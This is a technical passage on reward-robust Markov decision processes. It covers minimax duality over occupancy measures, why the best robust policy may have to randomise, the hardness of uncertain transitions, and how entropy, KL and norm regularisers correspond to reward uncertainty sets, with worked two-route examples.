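Any policy with memory has an occupancy d, which defines a stationary policy π(a | s) = d(s, a)/d(s). Substituting d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s) into the flow equations gives a linear system for the totals d(s), which has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The stationary policy's totals also solve this system, so the two policies have the same occupancy. They therefore have the same return under every reward function and the same worst case over any set U.

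Gadot and colleagues state the result for convex, compact sets, but they wrongly claim in the proof that a stationary policy can match the original policy's behaviour at every time step. Consider a single state in which the agent takes one action at step 0 and another from then on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted occupancies of the two actions are 1 and 9, so the matching stationary policy takes the first action with probability 0.1 at every step. The two policies behave differently at step 0, but the result still holds because their discounted occupancies agree and only these affect the return. Grand-Clément proves the result using occupancies and assumes only compactness.

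All this assumes that the agent does not observe its rewards during the run. Grand-Clément shows why this matters with an example that has one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy picks each action with probability 1/2 and has an expected discounted return of 5. An agent that observes its rewards can try one action at random and then stay with whichever gives 1, for an expected return of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

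This advantage disappears if the set also contains every blend of the two reward functions. The adversary can then give both actions a reward of 0.5, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, and the best guarantee is again 5. For any convex, compact set, seeing the rewards does not raise the best guarantee, though it may raise the return when the true reward is not the worst one. Adding the blends to a set can therefore lower the best guarantee, but only if the agent can see rewards.

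### Swapping the order of play

In the max-min problem the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the reward. Suppose instead that the adversary commits first and the agent responds with the best policy for that reward. Moving second can't hurt the agent, so

max over π of min over R of ⟨R, d⟩ ≤ min over R of max over π of ⟨R, d⟩.

Gadot et al. and Grand-Clément both prove that the two sides are equal if U is convex and compact. The occupancy measures form a convex, compact polytope, and the return ⟨R, d⟩ is linear in each of R and d when the other is fixed. The order of the maximum and minimum therefore doesn't matter, by a standard minimax theorem.

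In the two-route example, an agent that knows the rewards earns nine times the larger of the two. If the adversary lowers only A's reward, the agent goes to B. The adversary's best choice is therefore to lower both until they are equal, at some point (c, c) on the edge of the disc:

(1 − c)² + (0.9 − c)² = 0.25.

The smaller solution is c = 0.6. The errors are then 0.4 and 0.3, whose L2 norm is 0.5, and both routes are worth 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. No policy can guarantee more, since the rewards might be (0.6, 0.6).

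The worst error in a disc points in the direction of the occupancies, so we can use this to find a policy that does guarantee 5.4. The point (0.6, 0.6) is worst for the policy with x : (1 − x) = 0.4 : 0.3, which gives x = 4/7, or about 0.57. This policy's robust return is 8.61 − 3.21 = 5.4.

The swap also gives a way to check how close a policy is to optimal without solving the full problem. Any policy's robust return is a lower bound on the best guarantee, and the agent's best return under any single member of U is an upper bound. A policy that splits evenly between the routes has a robust return of 5.37, and the upper bound from the point (0.6, 0.6) shows that this is within 0.03 of the optimum.

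But training an ordinary agent on the adversary's best reward function may not produce a robust policy. At (0.6, 0.6) every policy, robust or not, earns 5.4, so a standard solver might return "always go to A", which guarantees only 4.5, or "always go to B", which guarantees 3.6. Grand-Clément suggests primal-dual algorithms, which work on the occupancy measure and the reward together and need only a way to optimise over U.

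The swap requires U to be convex. Suppose t could only be −1 or 1 on the earlier line, making the rewards either (1.4, 0.8) or (0.6, 1). If the adversary moves first, its best choice is t = 1, and the agent goes to B and earns 9, whereas an agent that moves first can guarantee only 8.28. If U contains the whole line, the adversary can choose t = 0.2, where both routes give a reward of 0.92 per step, and the agent gets 8.28 whichever side moves first.

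### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With a known reward, some corner of the polytope of occupancy measures is optimal, so some deterministic policy is too. The robust return is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each member of U, so it is concave and its maximum may lie between corners. On the disc, the two corners give robust returns of 4.5 and 3.6, while the point between them with x = 4/7 gives 5.4. The return is higher there because the agent uses both routes and the adversary has to divide a limited error between them.

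Coupling between the rewards of different actions in the same state can also make the best policy a randomized one. In the one-state example with two actions, the set is s-rectangular because there is only one state, yet the best policy takes each action half the time. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, every reward can take its lowest value at once, so the agent faces an ordinary problem with those lowest rewards and a deterministic policy is enough.

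| Convex, compact reward set | Does the recursion give the robust return? | Is one policy best from every start? | Is a deterministic policy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s,a)-rectangular | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| s-rectangular | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Coupled | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Randomisation has practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément mentions health care, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a treatment should depend on a random draw. But a designer who insists on a deterministic policy in the two-route example gives up 0.9 of guaranteed return.

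### Where the argument breaks for uncertain transitions

The favorable results for coupled rewards depend on the set of occupancy measures staying the same whatever the adversary does. If the transition kernel P is uncertain, the adversary's choice of P multiplies the occupancy measure d in the flow equations. Each kernel then has its own polytope of occupancy measures, and the return is no longer linear in the adversary's choice.

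This invalidates the argument for stationary policies, because a stationary policy that matches one with memory under one kernel may not match it under another. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The two possible kernels differ in which action leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy mixes the actions equally and guarantees a discounted return of 2.37. An agent with memory sees where its first action leads and chooses correctly from then on, which raises the guarantee to 4.29. An agent can learn about an unknown kernel from the states it visits, but when the kernel is known, it can't learn anything about the reward from them.

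Even the worst case for a fixed policy becomes hard to find when transition probabilities are coupled. Suppose a run reaches its goal only by passing two gates, and the chance of passing is p at the first gate and 1 − p at the second. If p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.7, the chance of success p(1 − p) is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.21 at p = 0.7, and higher than 0.21 just below p = 0.7. An adversary that starts near 0.7 and lowers the chance of success in small steps therefore gets stuck at 0.21. This can't happen with uncertain rewards on a convex set, because a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so every local minimum is also a global one.

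Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard for general polyhedral kernel sets, even for one fixed stationary policy. Li and colleagues explain that, unless P = NP, this rules out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the input size and the number of digits of accuracy.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof of hardness, adapted from Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no choices. The states are the nodes of a graph with n nodes, and the agent earns 1 whenever it is at its starting node. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the edges to keep the agent away from the starting node for as long as possible. The probabilities into each node must also sum to 1, and this rule is the only thing that couples the rows of the kernel. It limits the average time between visits to the starting node to n steps, so the return can't fall below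 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary reaches this bound only if the graph has a tour that visits every node once and comes back, and deciding whether a graph has such a tour is NP-hard.

Researchers have responded by restricting the kernel sets or by accepting approximate answers. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (2023), Goyal and Grand-Clément assume that each row of the kernel is a known mixture of a few uncertain factors:

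P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i u_i(s, a) w_i(s′).

In the factor model, the weights u_i are known but the distributions w_i are not. In a model of patients' health, for example, a few underlying conditions might drive the changes in every state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that some deterministic policy is optimal if the factors vary independently of each other. But an earlier version of that paper, by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), shows that if nothing restricts the rewards, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are compatible with a Bellman-type recursion. The factor model avoids this limit only by assuming that rewards don't depend on the next state. Under that assumption, shared factors give the same worst-case returns as a rectangular set, so the agent still prepares for every state to go wrong at once, which is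 the pessimism that coupling is meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues keep general convex kernel sets and change how they search for the worst case. One of their methods adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps to escape local minima. It finds the true worst case but is slow. Their faster method solves a series of linear problems over the set, without noise. Its error grows as the set gets further from rectangular, so it is least reliable on strongly coupled sets.

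The work of Kumar and colleagues comes closest to the norm balls used for rewards. They limit the L_p norm of the error in the whole kernel to β and divide this ball into infinitely many (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of sharing out the budget. The same division works for rewards: the disc is a union of rectangles, and the one with half-widths 0.4 and 0.3 has its lowest corner at (0.6, 0.6). For kernels, the adversary chooses how much error b(s, a) to spend on each pair and a single direction k in which to shift probability, away from valuable next states. The largest possible loss of return is

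γ · max over b and k of ⟨k, v⟩ ⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, v_b⟩),

where v and d are the policy's value function and occupancy under the nominal kernel, and v_b is its value function if b were the reward. Without the denominator, the adversary could choose b and k separately, and the choice of b would be the same linear problem as for rewards. The denominator appears because a shift in probability also changes how often the agent later visits the states where further shifts occur.

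Kumar and colleagues argue that the known hardness proof doesn't apply to these balls, since it needs a set with many separate linear constraints. They fairly call the problem "potentially tractable", because ruling out that proof doesn't show that an efficient algorithm exists, and their formula still requires a search over products of b and k. They also assume that β is small enough to keep every probability non-negative.

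Results for uncertain rewards can fail when the transition kernel is uncertain too. If rewards depend on the next state, the expected reward of an action is a sum of transition probabilities times rewards. Grand-Clément shows that when both are uncertain, evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard even if the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the expected reward no longer involves transition probabilities, and the robust recursion works again, but only for s-rectangular sets.

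## Policy regularisers as protection against reward changes

On an s-rectangular set, the robust Bellman recursion finds the worst row of rewards in every state at every update. For many sets, the worst case has a formula that depends only on the policy's action probabilities in that state, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary problem with a regulariser. Conversely, many common algorithms already give a bonus for random behaviour, mostly to encourage exploration or stabilise training, and this bonus also protects against certain reward errors. Statisticians have long known of similar links, but *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) lists only four works that relate robustness to regularisation in reinforcement learning.

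### From a worst case to a penalty

Let c = R0 − R be the cut, the amount by which the true reward falls short of the nominal one. A negative cut is a rise. Because d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s), a policy's return under R is

⟨R0, d⟩ − Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a | s) c(s, a).

The adversary wants the second term to be as large as possible. It can't change d(s), and on an s-rectangular set it chooses the cuts in each state separately, so it can maximise each inner sum on its own. Suppose the cuts in state s have an L_p norm of at most α_s. The inner sum weights them by π_s, the vector of action probabilities in s, so by the dual-norm rule its maximum is α_s‖π_s‖_q. The robust return is therefore

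⟨R0, d⟩ − Σ_s d(s) α_s ‖π_s‖_q.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved this for L2 balls and noted that other norms work the same way. The L2 norm of π_s is 1 if the policy always takes the same action in s, and 1/√n if it chooses evenly among n actions, so the penalty favours randomised policies.

Take a single state with two actions, whose nominal rewards are 1 and 0.9 per step, and an L2 radius of 0.5. A policy that plays the first action with probability x guarantees

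0.9 + 0.1x − 0.5√(x² + (1−x)²)

per step. This is the return on the disc in the two-route example divided by nine, so the maximum is again at x = 4/7, with worst cuts of 0.4 and 0.3 and a guarantee of 0.6.

The exponent p matters as much here as the radius:

| Limit on the two cuts | Penalty | Best probability of the first action | Guaranteed reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 0.5 | 0.5 · max(x, 1−x) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
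| L2 norm at most 0.5 | 0.5 · √(x² + (1−x)²) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| L∞ norm at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row is an (s,a)-rectangular set, where all rewards can take their lowest values at once. If α(s, a) is the radius for the reward at (s, a), the robust return is ⟨R0 − α, d⟩, so the penalty only subtracts each radius from its reward. If all the radii are equal, every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

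### From a penalty back to a set

To find the set that belongs to a given regulariser, one uses the convex conjugate. Let Ω be a convex penalty on the action probabilities in one state. Its conjugate is

Ω*(c) = max over p of [⟨p, c⟩ − Ω(p)],

where p ranges over all probability distributions on the actions. Applying the conjugate twice gives back the original function (if Ω is convex and has no jumps), so

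Ω(π) = max over c of [⟨π, c⟩ − Ω*(c)].

Subtracting both sides from the nominal reward gives

⟨π, R0⟩ − Ω(π) = min over c of [⟨π, R0 − c⟩ + Ω*(c)].

The right-hand side is a game in which the adversary may choose any cuts c, but Ω*(c) is then added to the agent's return.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this for any concave objective in the occupancy measure. They also proved that the regularised optimum is an optimal policy for the worst-case reward. They call this striking, but it is a weaker result than it sounds. For entropy and many other regularisers, they show that the worst-case reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Every policy has the same return under such a reward and is therefore optimal for it, just as both routes were equally good at (0.6, 0.6).

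A price is not yet an uncertainty set, but one more step turns it into one. Because probabilities sum to 1, adding a constant k to every cut also adds k to Ω*(c). So take any cuts c and subtract Ω*(c) from each of them. The new cuts have a price of zero. The average cut under π has fallen by Ω*(c), which is exactly what the adversary no longer pays, so the adversary is no worse off. It can therefore restrict itself to cuts whose price is zero or less:

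Ω(π) = max {⟨π, c⟩ : Ω*(c) ≤ 0}.

Multiplying by d(s) and summing over states shows that the regularised return equals the worst-case return over an s-rectangular set. This set contains the nominal reward exactly when Ω*(0) ≤ 0. Since Ω*(0) = −min Ω, this condition holds exactly when the penalty Ω is never negative.

### KL divergence and entropy

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As a regulariser, it penalises departures from a reference policy π0:

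Ω(π_s) = τ Σ_a π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/π0(a | s)],

where the temperature τ sets the strength. To find the conjugate, maximise Σ p(a)c(a) − τ Σ p(a) log[p(a)/π0(a)] over distributions p. Setting the derivative equal to the same constant for every action gives p(a) proportional to π0(a)e^(c(a)/τ), and substituting this back gives

Ω*(c) = τ log Σ_a π0(a) e^(c(a)/τ).

The condition Ω*(c) ≤ 0 then becomes

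Σ_a π0(a | s) e^(c(s, a)/τ) ≤ 1 in every state s.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derived this set and the worst reward cuts for a given policy, c(s, a) = τ log[π(a | s)/π0(a | s)]. The adversary lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of those it takes less often.

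In the one-state example with τ = 0.5 and a uniform reference, the best policy plays the first action with probability 0.55. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.0475 and raises the other's by 0.0525, so both rewards become 0.9525, which is the policy's guaranteed reward.

Maximum-entropy methods instead add τ times the entropy −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) to the reward. With n actions, the entropy bonus equals τ log n minus the KL penalty for a uniform reference. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does affect the uncertainty set, which becomes

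Σ_a e^(c(s, a)/τ) ≤ 1.

With two or more actions, every cut must now be negative, so the set contains only reward functions that are higher than R0 everywhere.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, gave an example with two actions, rewards of 2 and 1, and τ = 1. The entropy objective peaks at 2.31, although no policy can earn more than 2 under the nominal reward. They concluded that maximum-entropy methods are not robust to their own training reward. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that this conclusion, and the related suggestion that a stronger bonus might reduce robustness, come from using entropy rather than divergence. Switching to divergence subtracts log 2 from the objective, which gives a guarantee of 1.62 for the same policy. The uncertainty set then contains the nominal reward and grows with τ.

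The original theorem also contains a second error. Eysenbach and Levine allow the adversary a positive budget ε, but their proof drops it, so the entropy objective equals the worst-case return only when ε = 0. Ashlag and colleagues later restated the result with the temperature, log n and ε all included, although the worst-case reward they list still lacks a term τ log n. In their version, relaxing the set's condition to Ω*(c) ≤ ε lowers the guarantee by ε per step. The budget doesn't affect which policy is best, so one can choose it after training.

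### Which errors these sets contain

The KL set is a poor model of a reward that is too high for every action. With a budget of zero, the average cut under the reference policy can't be positive, so one action's reward can fall only if another's rises. The cuts of 0.4 and 0.3 from the L2 example are therefore outside this set at every temperature. Including them at τ = 0.5 requires a budget of 0.35, which lowers the guarantee from 0.95 to 0.60 and does not change the policy.

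When the budget is zero, the fall in any single reward, c(s, a), must also stay below τ log[1/π0(a | s)]. At τ = 0.5, this limit is 0.35 for an action with reference probability 1/2 and 2.3 for one with reference probability 0.01. A KL penalty therefore protects most against errors in the rewards of actions that the reference rarely takes, which is relevant to its use in language-model training.

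Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in a grid world where the agent gains 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With a weak regulariser these changes are small, and the policy is almost deterministic.

### Does the set move with the policy?

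Eysenbach and Levine's set requires the expected sum of log Σ_a e^(c(s_t, a)) over the policy's own runs to be at most ε, so a policy that visits different states faces a different set. This is a serious objection because a max-min problem is supposed to test all policies against the same reward functions. Otherwise, a policy's high worst-case return may only mean that its set was less demanding. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, still define the entropy and KL sets with averages of this kind.

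For these two regularisers, however, this dependence does not help the adversary. By the definition of the conjugate, the average reward cut in a state is at most Ω(π_s) + Ω*(c_s). Averaging this bound over the policy's state visits shows that no reward function in the moving set can reduce the policy's return by more than its total penalty plus ε. A fixed set that gives every state an equal share of the budget already allows the adversary to reduce the return by this much. Eysenbach and Levine use such a fixed set in their worked examples and describe its adversary as weaker, but each policy has the same worst-case return under both sets, even though the moving set contains additional reward functions.

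In Derman and colleagues' version, the set's dependence on the policy does matter. They look for (s,a)-rectangular sets that reproduce the standard regularisers. For KL, their set lets the reward of each action be anything from R0(s, a) − τ log[π(a | s)/π0(a | s)] upwards (they take τ = 1). In the one-state example, both intervals start at 0.9525 for the best policy. If one holds these intervals fixed, every policy guarantees 0.9525, so the agent has no reason to mix actions. By contrast, on the fixed KL set, always playing the first action guarantees only 0.65, because the adversary can concentrate its changes on that action.

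One explanation for why the uncertainty set depends on the policy is that standard regularisers are defined on policies and not on state-action pairs. The more basic cause is that each reward is restricted to an independent interval. A fixed (s,a)-rectangular set can only subtract a fixed number from each reward, so it can't reproduce an entropy bonus, although a set that couples the actions within each state can.

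| Regulariser in state s | Is the set fixed before training? | Condition on the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| α_s‖π_s‖_q | Yes | ‖c_s‖_p ≤ α_s |
| KL to a fixed reference | Yes | Σ_a π0(a) e^(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1 |
| Entropy with fixed τ | Yes, but R0 is outside it | Σ_a e^(c(a)/τ) ≤ 1 |
| Entropy with automatically tuned τ | No, its size changes during training | The same, with the current τ |
| KL to the previous policy | No, it changes at every update | The KL condition, with the previous policy as π0 |

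The same holds for any other convex penalty that depends only on the action probabilities in each state, such as the Tsallis entropy penalty (‖π_s‖₂² − 1)/2. This penalty is negative for any policy that randomises over actions, so one has to subtract its minimum for the set to contain R0.

If the set changes with the policy, the equivalence alone is weak evidence of robustness. Any penalty can be written as a worst case over some policy-dependent set, because the set for each policy can consist of the nominal reward minus that policy's penalty. The finished policy is still guaranteed a return of at least the regularised objective for every reward function in its final set, but another policy might do better on that set.

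With a tuned temperature, this guarantee can still be useful, although the designer learns the size of the set only after training. With a KL penalty to the previous policy, the guarantee becomes true by definition, because the old and new policies coincide once training converges. The penalty is then zero, and the set contains only reward functions under which the policy earns at least its nominal return.

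### What the experiments tested

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and evaluated them under the worst-case reward, r − log π. Maximum-entropy and standard training both achieved high nominal returns, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well under the worst-case reward. However, the expected sum of r − log π is the maximum-entropy objective itself, so the experiment shows that agents do better on the objective they trained on. The result would have been the same even if the uncertainty set were unrelated to realistic reward errors.

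Husain and colleagues ran a more independent test with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses an entropy bonus. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pole upright, they added noise with a mean of 5 to the training reward wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, which made bad states look better than they were. Some entropy regularisation improved the true return, but a weight of 1 did worse than smaller weights. A moderate weight also worked best in a similar test in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where 2.5 was too high.

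These results make it plausible that an entropy bonus helps against errors it wasn't designed for. But entropy also improves exploration, which may explain part of the gain, and Husain and colleagues didn't check whether their altered rewards fall within the uncertainty set for each entropy weight. The drop at high weights is what we would expect if the set had grown too large.

### Cheaper planning and uncertain transitions

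The penalty formula also reduces computation time. Derman and colleagues compared three ways of evaluating a fixed policy on a 5 × 5 grid. The ordinary method took 0.008 seconds and the regularised one 0.02, while a robust method that solved a minimisation problem at every update took 54.8 seconds to reach the same values as the regularised one. For planning, the times were 0.01, 0.03 and 118.6 seconds. The experiment used (s,a)-rectangular sets for both rewards and transitions. If only the rewards were uncertain, one could subtract the radius from each reward in advance, so the comparison overstates the time saved on reward-robust problems. They also measured only speed, not returns under wrong rewards.

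For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues add a second penalty. If the error in the transition probabilities out of state s has an L2 norm of at most β_s, the total penalty in that state is

α_s‖π_s‖ + γβ_s‖v‖‖π_s‖,

where v is the value function. They call these problems twice regularised because the penalty depends on both the policy and the values. Their convergence proof needs a small β_s: with γ = 0.9 and 25 states, it must be below about 0.022. The ball also contains errors after which the probabilities no longer sum to 1. As a result, adding the same constant to every reward changes the penalty, although it shouldn't affect how policies compare.

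Some dependence on v is unavoidable. Ashlag and colleagues prove that a nonzero regulariser that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel cannot equal the worst case over a set of transition kernels. This is because doubling every reward doubles the loss from a wrong kernel but leaves such a regulariser unchanged.

### Errors that span several states

Policy regularisers treat errors in different states as independent. In the two-route example, the agent has only one action in A and one in B, so ‖π_s‖ is 1 in both. With a radius of 0.5 in each, the total penalty is 4.5 for every policy, so the agent always goes to A. Mixing the two routes would give a better guarantee of 5.4 on the disc.

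Moving the errors to the start state recovers the better guarantee in this example. Potential-based shaping, which Liu, Summa and colleagues build on, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. If Φ is zero in the start state, no policy's return changes. An error of u per step in A is therefore equivalent to a single error of 9u in the reward for choosing A, and likewise for B. The disc of radius 0.5 becomes a disc of radius 4.5 around the two rewards in the start state. The penalty is then 4.5√(x² + (1−x)²), and the best policy again guarantees 5.4.

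Liu, Summa and colleagues instead use shaping to stop the adversary from wasting updates on reward changes that have no effect on the agent. They keep one representative of each group of reward functions that differ only by shaping, and prove that this leaves the optimal robust return unchanged. They report higher returns and faster training than several robust baselines, a gain that must therefore come from easier optimisation.

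Moving the errors works in the two-route example because a single decision determines which route the agent takes. If many sequences of decisions lead to the same state, an error in that state's reward affects all of them, and in general no set of independent errors in earlier states can represent it. The regulariser then has to depend on how often the policy visits each state, as state entropy and norm penalties on the occupancy measure do.

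## Penalties on how often states are visited

When an uncertainty set links the rewards of different states, the adversary's best change to those rewards depends on the agent's visits to all of these states. If the transition kernel is known, the visits affect this choice only through the occupancy measure d, so the penalty is a function of d alone.

### The largest loss a set allows

Let C be the set of all cuts c = R0 − R, one for each reward function R in U. The return is linear in the reward, so a policy with occupancy d has the robust return

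⟨R0, d⟩ − max over c in C of ⟨c, d⟩.

This is the nominal return minus the largest loss the set allows at the policy's occupancy measure. The maximum is called the support function of C. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* applies the formula to s-rectangular sets, where the maximum splits into one term per state, but the formula holds for any compact set.

Grand-Clément evaluates policies in the same way and also lets the reward depend on the next state. The weight on R(s, a, s′) is then d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a), which favors actions with unpredictable outcomes under an L2 limit. A state-action pair visited four times contributes 4 to the norm if it always leads to the same next state, but √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 if it leads to two next states equally often.

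Losses from separate sources of error add up. Suppose a faulty sensor in the two-route example may overstate each uncertain reward by up to 0.1, on top of an error in the disc of radius 0.5. The sensor adds 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 to every policy's loss, so the best policy stays the same and its guarantee falls from 5.4 to 4.5.

Any continuous convex penalty Ω(d) can be turned back into an uncertainty set, as the previous section did for penalties on action probabilities. The set contains every reward cut c with ⟨c, d⟩ ≤ Ω(d) for all occupancy measures d, and the largest loss it can cause a policy with occupancy measure d is exactly Ω(d). Every such penalty therefore protects against a set of reward errors that does not depend on the policy.

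### The worst reward in a norm ball

If the L_p norm of the cuts is at most α, Hölder's inequality gives

⟨c, d⟩ ≤ ‖c‖_p ‖d‖_q ≤ α‖d‖_q.

The adversary reaches this bound if both steps hold with equality. The second step requires it to use its whole budget. The first requires c(s, a)^p to be proportional to d(s, a)^q, so c(s, a) must be proportional to d(s, a)^(q/p). From 1/p + 1/q = 1 it follows that q/p = q − 1. The list of numbers d(s, a)^(q−1) has an L_p norm of ‖d‖_q^(q−1), and rescaling it to α gives the worst reward:

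R(s, a) = R0(s, a) − α (d(s, a)/‖d‖_q)^(q−1).

The robust return is

⟨R0, d⟩ − α‖d‖_q.

Gadot and colleagues derived both formulas and named the penalty "frequency regularisation". They compare it to entropy because it grows as the agent's visits become more concentrated.

The exponent p determines how strongly the cuts depend on the number of visits. Suppose the agent goes to A with probability 0.8, so A gets four times as many visits as B. The cut in A is then sixteen times the cut in B for p = 1.5, four times for p = 2, and twice for p = 3. For p = ∞, both cuts are α. For p = 1, the whole cut goes to the most visited pair, and if several pairs tie, the adversary may divide it among them in any way.

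The s-rectangular penalty from the previous section has a similar form. With the same radius α in every state, it is α Σ_s d(s)‖π_s‖_q. Since d(s)‖π_s‖_q is the L_q norm of the occupancies in state s, this penalty adds up the norms of the individual states. Frequency regularisation instead takes the L_q norm of those norms, which is never larger than their sum.

The robust return is concave in d, so the best policy for p = 2 can be found by solving a convex programme with one square-root term. For p = 1 the programme is linear and maximises ⟨R0, d⟩ − αz subject to the flow equations and d(s, a) ≤ z for every state-action pair. Both programmes require a known transition kernel and enough memory to store a table of all pairs.

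### Three norms on two routes

With radius 0.5, the three usual norms recommend different policies, as they did for two actions in a single state:

| Limit on the cuts | Robust return | Best probability of A | Guarantee | Worst cuts in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm at most 0.5 | 8.1 + 0.9x − 4.5 max(x, 1−x) | 1/2 | 6.3 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| L2 norm at most 0.5 | 8.1 + 0.9x − 4.5√(x² + (1−x)²) | 4/7 | 5.4 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
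| L∞ norm at most 0.5 | 8.1 + 0.9x − 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For the L2 ball, setting the slope to zero gives 2x − 1 = 0.2√(x² + (1−x)²). The solution is x = 4/7, where both sides equal 1/7.

Under the L1 limit, the adversary cuts the reward only on the route the agent uses more. If that route is A, sending another 1% of all runs there raises the nominal return by 0.009 but adds 0.045 to the loss, so the agent splits its visits evenly. At this even split (x = 1/2), the agent loses the same amount however the adversary divides the cut between the routes. The table gives the division that makes both rewards 0.7, so that the agent can't gain by changing its policy. Under the L∞ limit, every policy loses the same amount, so the agent chooses A for its higher nominal reward.

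Under the L1 limit, the agent switches from always choosing A to an even split as soon as the radius α exceeds 0.1. Under the L2 limit, its policy changes gradually as α grows, and under the L∞ limit it never changes.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the guarantees that an L1 set is the best choice. At equal radii the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square, so the L1 agent simply faces fewer possible errors. An equal radius means only that the largest error in a single reward is the same. Suppose the designer instead wants each set to be just large enough for both rewards to be 0.3 too high at once:

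| Norm | Radius needed | Best probability of A | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.85 |
| L2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 5.89 |
| L∞ | 0.30 | 1.00 | 6.30 |

The order of the guarantees is now reversed. To include errors of 0.3 in both rewards, the L1 set must also allow an error of 0.6 in a single reward.

The differences grow with the number of state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, a policy that divides its ten discounted visits equally among 100 pairs loses at most 0.05 under the L1 limit, 0.5 under the L2 limit and 5 under the L∞ limit. A policy that visits a single pair all ten times loses at most 5 under each limit. An L1 radius chosen for a small problem can therefore give almost no protection in a large one if the errors are spread over the whole reward table.

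### Weights, correlations and features

The other sets defined by norms or covariances have closed forms too, because a change of variables turns each of them into a ball.

| Set | Largest loss | Worst cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted L_p ball | α‖d̂‖_q, where d̂ = d/w^(1/p) | α w^(−1/p) (d̂/‖d̂‖_q)^(q−1) |
| Covariance ellipsoid | α√(dᵀΣd) | αΣd/√(dᵀΣd) |
| Linear features | α√(fᵀMf), where f = Φᵀd | αΦMf/√(fᵀMf) |

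For the weighted ball, Gadot and colleagues give the correct robust return, but their worst reward lacks the factor w^(−1/p). This matters if one uses the formula to train an agent. With p = 2, a radius of 0.5 and weights of 4 for A and 1 for B, A's reward can be off by at most 0.25, but their formula would cut it by 0.5 for an agent that always goes to A. The correct worst-case cuts lead to a policy with x ≈ 0.87 and a guarantee of 6.84. The agent relies more on A than it does with the plain disc because A's reward is now better known. As a weight grows towards infinity, its entry drops out of the penalty, so the formula also covers a reward known exactly, such as the start state's.

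With an ellipsoid, the adversary can change rewards the agent never collects. Suppose, as before, that the errors in A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and α = 1. If the agent always goes to A, the worst cut in A is 0.2. The cut in B is 0.2 times the correlation, so at a correlation of −0.8 the reward in B rises by 0.16, which gives the agent a strong reason to use both routes. The best policy then has x ≈ 0.55 and guarantees 8.00. Uncorrelated errors give the disc of radius 0.2, with x ≈ 0.69 and a guarantee of 7.36. At a correlation of 0.8, the agent always goes to A and guarantees 7.20. A strong positive correlation makes the second route nearly useless as a hedge, so with a plain ball fitted to such errors, the agent would give up reward for diversification that doesn't work.

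For linear features, f is the policy's discounted total of each feature. The penalty depends only on these few totals, which one can estimate by averaging over runs, without estimating d. A penalty on visit frequencies need not favour an even spread. For example, on the line where A's reward is 1 − 0.4t and B's is 0.9 + 0.1t, the penalty is |0.9 − 4.5x|. It is zero at x = 0.2, the policy that guarantees 8.28, while an even split (x = 0.5) would lose up to 1.35.

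### State entropy as a penalty

Entropy, like a norm, can measure how concentrated visits are. Several exploration methods reward an agent for the entropy of its state distribution, and Ashlag and colleagues proved that optimizing with this bonus also solves a reward-robust problem.

Let ν(s) = (1−γ)d(s) be the share of discounted visits that go to state s, so that the shares sum to 1. Ashlag and colleagues' proofs use these shares. With N states, entropy H(ν) = −Σ_s ν(s) log ν(s), temperature τ and budget ε, their theorem gives the worst-case return per step, which is (1−γ) times the return, as

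(1−γ)⟨R0, d⟩ − τ(log N − H(ν)) − ε.

The uncertainty set contains every reward function whose cuts satisfy

(1/N) Σ_s e^(c(s)/τ) ≤ e^(ε/τ),

where c(s) is the average cut in state s under the policy's action probabilities. The quantity log N − H(ν) is the KL divergence of the visits from a uniform distribution over states. The result is thus the KL duality from the previous section with states in place of actions.

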